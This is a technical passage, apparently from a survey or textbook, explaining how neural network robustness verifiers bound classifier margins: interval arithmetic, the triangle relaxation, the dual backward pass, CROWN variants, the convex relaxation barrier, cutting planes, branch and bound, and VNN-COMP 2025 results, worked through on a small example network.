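Interval arithmetic takes less computation than any linear programme and gives a certificate by itself. Within the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, the input to a first-layer unit with weights v and bias a differs from its central value, v·x0 + a, by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of v. The ends of that range are the unit's pre-activation bounds l and u, and its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). A lower bound on the input to a unit in the next layer comes from multiplying each positive weight by the lower end of the output range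 it applies to and each negative weight by the upper end, then adding the products and the bias. Repeating this up to the last layer gives a lower bound on the margin.

In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2ε to 2ε around the origin, so each unit outputs at most 2ε. The margin is therefore at least

2 − 2ε − 2ε = 2 − 4ε,

which is positive for every ε below 1/2. Intervals alone certify a distance of 1/2, and the true ℓ∞ distance is 1. The loss again comes from treating the units as independent.

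This loss compounds with depth. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, give an example of a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05, one output varies only between 1.81 and 1.85. Interval arithmetic bounds it between −11.68 and 13.47, while their linear relaxation comes close to the true range.

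### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable unit, the graph of the ReLU between l and u consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. If z is the unit's input and y its output, the triangle is the set where

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Relaxing the programme of Tjeng and colleagues so that a can be fractional gives the same triangle. Its constraints y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) then require y/u ≤ a ≤ 1 − (y − z)/(−l). Such an a exists exactly when y/u ≤ 1 − (y − z)/(−l), and multiplying this inequality by −l·u gives the chord inequality.

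The triangle relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxed output can be as large as −u·l/(u − l). Stable units are linear over their input range, so they are encoded exactly without the triangle.

In the example network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the chord for each unit is y ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the two chords gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε.

The x2 terms cancel, and interval arithmetic cannot use this cancellation. Since x1 is at most ε, the outputs add up to at most 3ε and the margin is at least 2 − 3ε. The triangles give no better bound, because the input (ε, 0) with y1 = y2 = 1.5ε satisfies every constraint and attains 2 − 3ε. The bound is positive for every ε below 2/3, so the triangle relaxation certifies a radius of 2/3. In the real network each unit outputs ε at (ε, 0), and the true minimum margin is 2 − 2ε.

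### The full linear programme and its inputs

For a network with K hidden layers, let z_k and y_k be the vectors of inputs and outputs of the units in layer k, and let y_0 be the network's own input. The margin against one rival class is w·y_K + b, where w is the correct class's row of last-layer weights minus the rival's row, and b is the difference of their biases. (Bounding the two scores separately would be looser.) The programme for the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is:

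minimise w·y_K + b subject to

- x0 − ε ≤ y_0 ≤ x0 + ε in every coordinate;
- z_k = W_k y_(k−1) + b_k for k = 1, …, K;
- y = z for every unit that stays on in the ball, and y = 0 for every unit that stays off;
- y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and (u − l)y ≤ u(z − l) for every unstable unit.

The bounds l and u are constants in this programme, so we need to compute them before writing it down. The formula above gives them for the first layer. In the second layer, a unit's input depends on first-layer outputs constrained by the triangles, so l comes from a linear programme of the same kind that minimises this input, and u from another that maximises it. The third layer needs the bounds of the first two, and so on up the network.

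Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two hidden layers that is small enough to bound by hand. Its input lies within ℓ∞ distance 2 of (0, 1). The first-layer units receive 2x1 + x2, which ranges from −5 to 7, and −3x1 + 4x2, which ranges from −10 to 18. One second-layer unit receives 4y1 − 2y2, where y1 and y2 are the ReLU outputs of the first layer. Interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 4·7 − 2·0 = 28.

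The linear programme gives 24.5, with its solution at x = (2, 1.5). There y2 can be 0 and the first unit's input is 5.5, but the unit's chord allows an output of 7·(5.5 + 5)/12 = 6.125. The true maximum is 4·5.5 = 22, at the same x.

A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units needs up to 4,096 such programmes for the second and third layers, in addition to the programme for the margin. Wong and Kolter judged it impractically slow to solve even the final programme in the usual way for every image and rival class.

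### A bound from one backward pass

Their way round the solver is weak duality. Give each equation z_k = W_k y_(k−1) + b_k a vector of multipliers p_k and move it into the objective, which becomes

w·y_K + b + Σ p_k·(W_k y_(k−1) + b_k − z_k).

For any multipliers, the minimum of this expression subject to the remaining constraints is at most the minimum of the linear programme. It is easy to compute because none of the remaining constraints links one unit to another. Let c_k be the total coefficient on y_k. Then c_K = w, and every earlier c_k is W_(k+1) transposed times p_(k+1). An unstable unit with coefficients c and p contributes the minimum of c·y − p·z over its triangle. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so this contribution is the smallest of the three corner values −p·l, 0 and (c − p)·u.

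The last step is to choose the p that minimizes the loss. If c ≥ 0, any p between 0 and c makes all three corner values non-negative, so the unit adds no loss. If c < 0, some loss is unavoidable, and it is smallest when the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) give the same value, which happens at p = c·u/(u − l).

| Unit | Multiplier p | Contribution to the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always on | c | 0 |
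| always off | 0 | 0 |
| unstable, c ≥ 0 | α·c, for any α from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| unstable, c < 0 | c·u/(u − l) | −l·p, a negative number |

The calculation starts from c_K = w, finds p_K from the table, multiplies by the transposed weights to get c_(K−1), and continues down to the coefficients c_0 on the network's input. The minimum of c_0·x over the ball is c_0·x0 − ε‖c_0‖, with the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ ball and the dual norm in general. The final bound is

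b + Σ p_k·b_k + c_0·x0 − ε‖c_0‖ + (the contributions in the table).

Wong and Kolter call this calculation a dual network because it is almost the same as the backward pass that computes gradients in training. An ordinary backward pass multiplies each unit's coefficient by 1 or 0, depending on whether the unit is on, but this one multiplies an unstable unit's coefficient by a fraction.

In the example network, w = (−1, −1) and both units have u/(u − l) = 1/2, so p = (−1/2, −1/2). The input coefficients are −1/2 · (1, 1) − 1/2 · (1, −1) = (−1, 0), with ℓ1 norm 1. Each unit contributes −(−2ε)(−1/2) = −ε. The bound is 2 − ε − 2ε = 2 − 3ε, which equals the minimum of the linear programme.

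The same pass also gives the pre-activation bounds if the input of a single unit replaces the margin. Wong and Kolter run it one layer at a time, using each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's. This step takes the most computation, since it amounts to a pass for every input coordinate and every unstable unit. They also use the final bound as a training loss, because every step in computing it is differentiable.

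### The choice of lower slope

The only free values in the table are the numbers α, one for each unstable unit with a positive coefficient c. The pass replaces the ReLU by the chord above it when c is negative, and by the line y = αz when c is positive. This line lies below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1. The result is one linear function of the network's input that stays below the margin throughout the ball.

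Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. In the same year, Weng and colleagues derived the same bounds without duality by enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines, and named the method Fast-Lin. Because the lines are parallel, the multiplier does not depend on the sign of c, so one product of matrices gives both upper and lower bounds for a whole layer.

Because Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, its lower line drops below zero when z is negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For a unit with l = −3 and u = 1, that line allows an output of −0.75. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two lines have different slopes and chooses the lower one separately for each unit. CROWN certified distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.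 It also covers activation functions with no straight pieces, such as tanh, where a tangent serves as the upper line wherever the curve bends downwards.

The usual rule for a ReLU picks the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU. That area is (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2, so the best α is 1 when u exceeds −l and 0 when it does not. The rule looks at one unit at a time and can go wrong, as in the toy network of Marzari and colleagues. An upper bound on 4y1 − 2y2 needs the chord for y1 and a lower line for y2, which together give

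35/3 + (14/3 + 6α)·x1 + (7/3 − 8α)·x2.

The largest value of this expression over the ball depends strongly on α.

| Lower slope α for the unit with bounds −10 and 18 | Upper bound on 4y1 − 2y2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 28 |
| 7/24, the best value | 24.5 |
| 9/14, parallel lines | 31.5 |
| 1, smallest area | 38.7 |
| true maximum | 22 |

Both fixed rules give looser bounds here than interval arithmetic, which gave 28. A tool can avoid this with little extra computation by also computing the interval bound and keeping the tighter one. In the example network the slope makes no difference, because both units have negative coefficients and the bound uses only the chords.

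*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes α as variables and improves the bound by gradient ascent, a method known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop after any number of steps. With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best bound it can reach equals the minimum of the linear programme, because the slopes correspond to the programme's dual variables. Salman and colleagues showed this in 2019 and also tested these relaxations on a large scale. In the table above, the best slope gives 24.5, the same as the linear programme.

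α-CROWN can also do better than that programme. The linear programme takes l and u as constants, usually from a cheap method, whereas gradient ascent can adjust the slopes behind the pre-activation bounds at the same time and so shrink the triangles themselves. It cannot do better than a full chain of linear programmes in which every l and u is itself an optimum, since each of its intermediate bounds is a dual bound on one of those programmes. Its advantage over the chain is speed: the work consists of matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well.

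### A bound on the gradient

Weng and colleagues' other method, Fast-Lip, uses pre-activation bounds to bound the gradient over the ball, much as Hein and Andriushchenko did for smooth networks. For each input coordinate, it finds the largest absolute value the gradient entry could take if every unstable unit were free to be on or off. If L is the dual norm of the vector of these values, the certified radius is the smaller of f(x0)/L and ε.

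In the example network the gradient is −s1·(1, 1) − s2·(1, −1), where s1 and s2 are 1 for a unit that is on and 0 otherwise. The entries can reach 2 and 1 in absolute value, so L = 3 for an ℓ∞ ball and the certificate is 2/3. No single activation pattern attains both extremes. Patterns with at least one unit on have a gradient of ℓ1 norm 2, and using 2 in place of 3 would give the exact distance. The methods compare as follows at the origin:

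| Method | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intervals | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| triangle relaxation | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Fast-Lip | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| true distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fast-Lip certifies a larger ℓ2 radius than the triangle relaxation here, but on the larger trained networks of Weng and colleagues it usually certified a smaller radius than Fast-Lin, and the difference grew with depth.

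### Searching for the largest radius

Each of the linear bounds above is computed for a single ε. Changing ε changes the pre-activation bounds, so each trial repeats the whole calculation.

Wong and Kolter find the largest certified ε with Newton's method. At each step they compute the bound and its derivative with respect to ε, then move to the ε where the tangent line reaches zero. In the example network the bound is linear in ε, so one step is enough. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 1.7 and the slope is −3, which gives 0.1 + 1.7/3 ≈ 0.667. For an MNIST classifier, five or six steps per image were enough. The certified distance for correctly classified images was about 0.007 after ordinary training and about 0.1 after training on the dual bound with ε = 0.1.

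Bisection, which Weng and colleagues use, needs no derivative. Both searches work best if the bound falls steadily as ε grows. Wong and Kolter state that their certificate does. This is true of the linear programme, provided that the pre-activation bounds widen with the ball, since a wider triangle contains the narrower one. But it can fail for the fixed slope u/(u − l) that they use in practice. Take a network with one input and the margin

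0.02 + max(0, x) − 0.75x

near the point x0 = 1. (An extra unit that always stays on can supply the linear term.) The margin never falls below 0.02. For ε above 1 the ReLU is unstable and gets the lower slope (1 + ε)/(2ε), which changes with ε.

| ε | Fast-Lin bound on the margin | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.020 | passes |
| 1.4 | −0.023 | fails |
| 2.0 | 0.020 | passes |
| 2.1 | −0.017 | fails |

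The bound fails from about 1.10 to 1.82, passes again up to about 2.05 and fails at every larger radius. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 4 tries 2 first and ends near 2.05, while bisection on the interval from 0 to 3 tries 1.5 first and ends near 1.10. Both answers are valid certificates, because a pass at ε proves that the entire ball of radius ε is safe. The pass at 2 therefore proves that radius 1.4 is safe too, even though the bound fails there. Because the bound does not fall steadily as ε grows, bisection can certify a smaller radius than the bound allows, but any radius it certifies is safe.

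### What the first fast bounds achieved

In 2018, Weng and colleagues tested their methods on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 test images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. One MNIST network, with two layers of 20 units, was small enough for Reluplex to find the exact ℓ∞ distance, which averaged 0.078. Fast-Lin certified 0.031, and solving a linear programme for every bound raised this only to 0.032, so nearly all of the gap in the ℓ∞ norm came from the triangle relaxation. Linear programmes helped more in the ℓ2 norm. Fast-Lin certified 0.63, a linear programme for the margin alone certified 0.76, and linear programmes for every bound certified 0.92, while an attack gave an upper bound of 1.20.

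On larger networks the exact distance was out of reach, and the comparison is with an attack. These are the ℓ∞ results, with times per image on one processor core:

| Network (layers × units) | Fast-Lin | Linear programme | Attack bound | Fast-Lin time | Linear programme time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
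| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | – | 0.130 | 2.3 s | – |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | – | 0.0235 | 26 s | – |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | – | 0.0187 | 37 s | – |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | – | 0.0218 | 11 s | – |

Solving the linear programs became impractical above about 4,000 units. Fast-Lin could still handle larger networks, but its certificates weakened. The attack bound was about 4 times the certificate for the smallest network in the table and about 21 times for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The attacks may account for some of this gap, but on small networks they had usually come much closer than this to the exact distance, so most of the gap is probably due to loose certificates.

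The new bounds were still much tighter than an older one, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. On the MNIST network with three layers, the older bound certified 0.00007, about 300 times less than Fast-Lin. Researchers could also use the new bounds to compare training methods. On the same architecture, adversarial training raised the average Fast-Lin certificate from 0.022 to 0.173.

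### Bound propagation in 2025 and 2026

Current tools still use these linear bounds, mostly as a component of a larger search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both describe α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around CROWN and α-CROWN. It runs them on GPUs and combines them with branch and bound. When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as one unit being on or off, and bounds each case. For smaller networks it also uses the mixed-integer programme of Tjeng and colleagues, with α-CROWN supplying the pre-activation bounds.

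Fast bounds matter more inside such a search than in a single certificate, because the number of cases can be enormous. Xu and colleagues reported a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic search that solves a linear programme for each case, and up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of 2020. They also found that a search may never reach an answer if it relies only on backward passes that ignore the splits, because these passes can't detect when two splits contradict each other and no input satisfies both. A linear programme does detect this, so they solved one only where it was needed. β-CROWN, a later component, adds multipliers for the splits to the backward pass and so avoids a linear programme for each case.

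The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that one GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once, where each case is a smaller box of inputs. Splitting the input this way suits control problems with few input variables, but Xu and colleagues warn that it does not scale to images as large as those in CIFAR-10, where splitting on units works better. The memory and speed of a single GPU are also limits, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses how to spread the computation over several. Xu and colleagues had already built software that carries out the backward pass on general architectures, including Transformers, so the network need not be a plain stack of layers.

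The pre-activation bounds remain a main source of looseness, and Marzari and colleagues replace them with ranges estimated from random inputs in the ball. These ranges are tighter than the proven ones, and the resulting radii are up to 3.62 times as large as those of worst-case methods, including α-CROWN and β-CROWN. But random inputs can miss the point where a unit takes its extreme value, so the result holds with at least 99% confidence and is not a certificate. Marzari and colleagues present their approach as a complement to formal methods, for cases where those return no answer.

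## The limit of one-unit-at-a-time relaxations and how it is passed

Fast-Lin, CROWN, α-CROWN and the linear programme with triangles all certify an ℓ∞ radius of 2/3 at the origin of the example network, although the true distance is 1. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that all methods that relax each nonlinearity separately share a limit, the convex relaxation barrier. Certifying a larger radius requires either constraints that link several units or a search that splits the problem into cases.

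### One best value

Salman and colleagues give a general form of the relaxation, which keeps the linear equations between layers exact. For inputs within a unit's pre-activation bounds, the output may lie anywhere between a convex function below the nonlinearity and a concave function above it. The tightest pair of functions gives the convex hull of the nonlinearity's graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle. A looser pair enlarges the feasible set and cannot raise the minimum. So for given pre-activation bounds, using the tightest pair at every unit gives the best value any such method can reach.

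Fast-Lin and CROWN fit this form, bounding each unit's activation function with one line above and one below. Wong and Kolter's backward pass gives an approximate solution to the dual of such a relaxation. Fast-Lip lies outside the framework because it bounds the gradient instead. This let it certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.89 on the example network, while the triangle relaxation certifies only 0.83.

Taking the dual of the relaxed problem does not improve the bound, because Salman and colleagues prove that the dual's best value equals the minimum of the relaxation. The textbook condition for this zero gap requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and such a point may not exist here. For example, a unit with output between 0 and 1 may feed a second unit that receives this output minus 1. If a search has fixed the second unit to be on, the first output must be exactly 1, so it cannot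 be strictly below its upper limit. Their proof covers such cases as long as the enclosing functions have bounded slopes.

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues skipped the relaxation and took the dual of the original problem, with the true ReLUs in it. The second theorem of Salman and colleagues shows that this dual has the same value as the relaxation, so it gives no tighter a bound.

For ReLU networks, this follows from the backward pass of the previous section. An unstable unit contributes the minimum of c·y − p·z over its triangle, and this minimum occurs at a corner. In the dual of the original problem, the minimum is taken over only the two line segments of the ReLU's graph. All three corners of the triangle lie on that graph, so the two minima are equal for every choice of multipliers, and so are the best bounds.

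The same argument works for other nonlinearities, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set and over its convex hull. The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows, among others. It requires that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same input.

Under the best multipliers, each unit of the example network contributes −ε. This value occurs at both z = −2ε and z = 2ε, where the triangle touches the true ReLU, so the bound stays at 2 − 3ε and the dual of the original problem has a gap of ε.

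### How far the limit lies from the true distance

The common limit would matter little if it were close to the true distance, so Salman and colleagues computed it by solving the full chain of linear programmes. At about 10 seconds per programme, ten images on a network with 10,000 units would take one processor roughly 11 days. They ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years.

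They compared three certificates: the fast backward pass of Wong and Kolter, the same pass followed by an exact linear programme for the margin, and linear programmes for every bound. The upper bounds came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves the input in small steps to lower the margin and puts it back into the ball whenever it leaves. Because of the cost, the distance experiment used only ten test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are some of the mean ℓ∞ results on MNIST, with the median ratio between the attack bound and the best certificate:

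| Network | Training | Fast pass | Programme for the margin | Programmes for every bound | Attack bound | Median ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small convolutional | ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.6 |
| small convolutional | adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.155 | 1.8 |
| small convolutional | on the dual bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
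| 9 layers of 500 units | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.129 | 4.8 |

The attack bounds were about 1.5 to 5 times the best certificates for all the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, the median ratios ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1. Solving every linear programme improved on the fast pass by 26% in the first row and 37% in the last, which closes only a small part of the gap.

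The attack may account for some of the remaining gap, but Carlini and colleagues found that attack distances on small MNIST networks exceeded the true minimum by only about 12% on average, far too little to explain a factor of 2.6. The linear-programming searches also stopped at a resolution of 5% of the fast bound, so the certificates in those two columns could be slightly larger. Differences of about 5%, like those in the third row, are a single step of the search.

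A second experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε. Attacks bound this share from below and certificates bound it from above. The mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, with a time limit of one hour, gives bounds on both sides. These two MNIST networks have the same architecture, two hidden layers of 100 units, and the radius is 0.1 for both training and testing:

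| Training | Error without attack | Found by PGD | Mixed-integer bounds | Programmes for every bound | Fast pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adversarial | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on the dual bound | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the mixed-integer solver proved some images safe that no one-unit-at-a-time relaxation can certify, and these make up at least 27% of the test images. For the other network, the best relaxation comes within three percentage points of the exact answer. The barrier therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained, and Salman and colleagues point out that it need not prevent training networks with good certificates.

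### Where the loss comes from

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. The relaxation bounds each pre-activation in a layer by a separate interval, which loses information about which values can occur together. The bounds for each layer also depend on the bounds for earlier layers, so errors accumulate with depth. Finally, each unstable ReLU adds some loss.

The example network has one hidden layer, so only the first and third sources apply. Its units receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1 and z1 − z2 = 2x2, the possible pairs fill a diamond with corners (±2ε, 0) and (0, ±2ε). The intervals alone allow every pair in the surrounding square, including its corner (2ε, 2ε).

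The worst point of the triangle relaxation, z1 = z2 = ε and y1 = y2 = 1.5ε, uses that corner. It is a weighted average of two cases. In the first, with weight 3/4, both units receive 2ε and output 2ε. In the second, with weight 1/4, both receive −2ε and output 0. Neither case can occur, because the first requires x1 = 2ε and the second requires x1 = −2ε, and both values lie outside the ball.

### Joint constraints on several units

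The direct remedy is to relax both units together. Their joint hull is the smallest convex set that contains every true combination of x1, x2, y1 and y2 for inputs in the ball. All those combinations satisfy

y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + ε.

The inequality y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + ε holds in all four activation patterns. The left side is 2x1 if both units are on, x1 + x2 if only the first is on, x1 − x2 if only the second is on, and 0 if neither is. Each of these is at most x1 + ε because x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε. Since the inequality is linear, it also holds for all weighted averages of these points, and so throughout the joint hull. The two triangles together gave only y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 2ε.

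Since x1 is at most ε, the margin is now at least 2 − 2ε. This is positive for every ε below 1, so the joint hull certifies the exact distance of 1.

In every network with one hidden layer, the joint hull of the whole layer gives the exact answer. This is because the margin is a linear function of the layer's outputs, so its minimum over the hull equals its minimum over the combinations of outputs the layer can produce. Sälzer and Lange proved that exact verification is NP-hard even for a single hidden layer, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always minimise over the hull. In deeper networks, relaxing each layer jointly can still lose precision between layers.

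In one standard description of the hull, each point is a weighted average of one point from every activation pattern, with a separate copy of the variables for each pattern. A group of k units needs up to 2^k copies, so practical methods work with small groups. A layer of 100 unstable units still contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so the method also has to choose which groups to use.

A 2018 relaxation by Anderson and colleagues combines ReLUs with the linear layer that feeds them. Salman and colleagues note that such relaxations can be tighter but need more complex constraints and more assumptions about the nonlinearity. Semidefinite relaxations can also exceed the limit of one-unit-at-a-time relaxations, by relating the units of a layer to one another through quadratic constraints.

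### Cutting planes

Most of the joint hull is irrelevant to any one question. In the example network a single inequality was enough, and a solver can add such inequalities only where they help. It first solves the relaxation with triangles, then looks for a linear inequality that every true combination satisfies but the relaxed solution violates. It adds this inequality, called a cutting plane or cut because it cuts off the false solution, and solves again.

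At the relaxed solution above, y1 + y2 is 3ε and x1 + ε is 2ε, so the inequality y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + ε is a cut. Adding it makes the relaxation exact for the margin. Each cut adds one constraint to the linear programme, or one multiplier to optimise in the dual. Finding good cuts is harder than adding them, because a valid inequality that the current solution already satisfies does not improve the bound.

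Cuts can also come from cases that a search has already settled. Take the 0-or-1 variables a1 and a2 of the mixed-integer programme, which record whether each unit is on. If both units are on, the margin is 2 − 2x1, which is positive in any ball of radius below 1. So no adversarial example in the ball has both units on, and the search for one may assume

a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

The mixed-integer constraints include y1 ≤ 2ε·a1 and y2 ≤ 2ε·a2. Adding them and applying the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1 gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2ε, so the margin is at least 2 − 2ε even when a1 and a2 are fractional. Settling one case and adding one cut is therefore enough to prove the whole ball safe.

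α,β-CROWN uses cuts in two of its components. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, GCP-CROWN brings general cutting planes into bound propagation, and BICCOS adds cuts inferred from the branch-and-bound search.

### Branch and bound

Splitting reduces the third source of looseness, since a unit fixed on or off needs no triangle relaxation. Branch and bound stops splitting a case once its lower bound on the margin is positive, and the lower bound for the whole ball is the smallest bound among the cases.

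In the example network, these are the bounds from the linear programme in each case:

| Case | Largest possible y1 + y2 | Bound on the margin | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no split | 3ε | 2 − 3ε | 2/3 |
| first unit off | 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 1 |
| first unit on | 3ε | 2 − 3ε | 2/3 |
| first on, second off | 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 1 |
| first on, second on | 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 1 |

When the first unit is on, the worst input moves from (ε, 0) to (ε, ε). There y1 is exactly 2ε, but the second unit receives 0, where its triangle is loosest, and the relaxation lets it output ε, so the sum is still 3ε. One split therefore leaves the certificate at 2/3, and by symmetry this holds whichever unit is split. Splitting both units removes both triangles and gives the exact distance. This takes only five bounds, because the case with the first unit off needs no further split.

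Splitting the ball instead of the units gives a different sequence of certificates. Cutting the ball in half at x1 = 0 raises the certificate to 3/4, and cutting the right half at x1 = ε/2 raises it to 5/6. Further cuts of this kind bring the certificate closer to 1, but it never reaches 1 because some piece always contains the corner (ε, ε), and in that piece the second unit is still unstable.

Each case also sets a condition on z, the input of the split unit, and β-CROWN builds this condition into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. If the case requires z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin cannot raise it inside that case, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole ball is a valid lower bound for the case. If the case requires z ≤ 0, β-CROWN adds βz instead. The backward pass treats these terms as extra coefficients, and gradient ascent improves β together with the slopes α.

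The multipliers can also be used to detect contradictory splits. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.6, 0), both units are unstable, but they cannot both be off, because their inputs add up to 2x1 and x1 is at least 0.1. If both were off, the margin would be 2. With the same multiplier β for both units, the bound is the minimum of 2 + 2βx1 over the ball, which is 2 + 0.2β. This grows without limit as β increases, which proves that no point in the ball turns both units off.

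The computation needed for branch and bound grows with the number of cases, which can reach 2^k for splits on k units. A GPU can manage the roughly one million cases that come from 20 units, but the 121 unstable units in one of the MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues give about 10^36. Branch and bound works on such networks only when most cases can be settled after a few splits.

Cuts work well with splitting because tighter bounds close cases earlier. A cut makes each bound slower to compute, but it reduces the total running time if it removes enough cases. In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the pre-activation bounds. They report that it more than halved both the size of the search and the running time on one control-theory problem.

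### What verifiers could solve in 2025

VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, compares these methods on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. Each question has a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark add up to at most six hours. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

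| Tool | Main method | Score out of 1,600 | Questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, cuts and branch and bound on GPUs | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning from logic solvers, with bounds on the units | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, with splits on inputs or units | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | zonotopes on GPUs, with splits on inputs and units | 987.2 | 1,872 |
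| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 593.3 | 1,439 |

Zonotopes are symmetric polytopes, and Fast-Lin's parallel lines produce sets of this shape. Star sets, which are images of polytopes under linear maps, are more general. The organisers conclude that the best tools are converging on branch-and-bound search with linear bound propagation on GPUs.

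The winner's results on five benchmarks show which questions are now within reach:

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| sentence classifiers, 128 ReLUs | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| image classifiers, 7 layers of 250 units | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
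| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The first row covers the networks Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Some questions about these networks originally took days to answer, and the runs on others never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all of them with a limit of about two minutes per question. The 3-SAT networks use the same kind of encoding as the hardness proof, with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all of these too. An NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances at this size.

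The unsolved questions are concentrated in the larger image classifiers. The share of solved questions does not estimate certified accuracy, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out the images that plain CROWN could verify, to make the questions harder.

Some of the claimed proofs are also wrong. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions as proved and got the highest score on that benchmark, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflict with a counterexample. The cause may be NNV's method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, claimed 795 proofs on the sentence classifiers, but α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the questions there and found counterexamples to all the rest.

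Because of rounding, a counterexample close to the decision boundary may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In the scores above, a counterexample counts only if it also violates the property on the organisers' machine. With a tolerance of 10^−6, α,β-CROWN's score rises to the full 1,600 and NNV's falls to 697.3, with 19 of its answers counted as incorrect.

The 2025 ranking may already be out of date, because *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh contest with similar procedures, with results to be presented in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026.

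The contest's robustness questions fix a radius in advance. Radii close to the true distance are usually the hardest to settle. In the example network, the triangle relaxation settles every radius below 2/3 without a split. Between 2/3 and 1, a verifier needs splits, cuts or joint constraints, and a bisection search for the distance ends in that range.

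## Semidefinite relaxations

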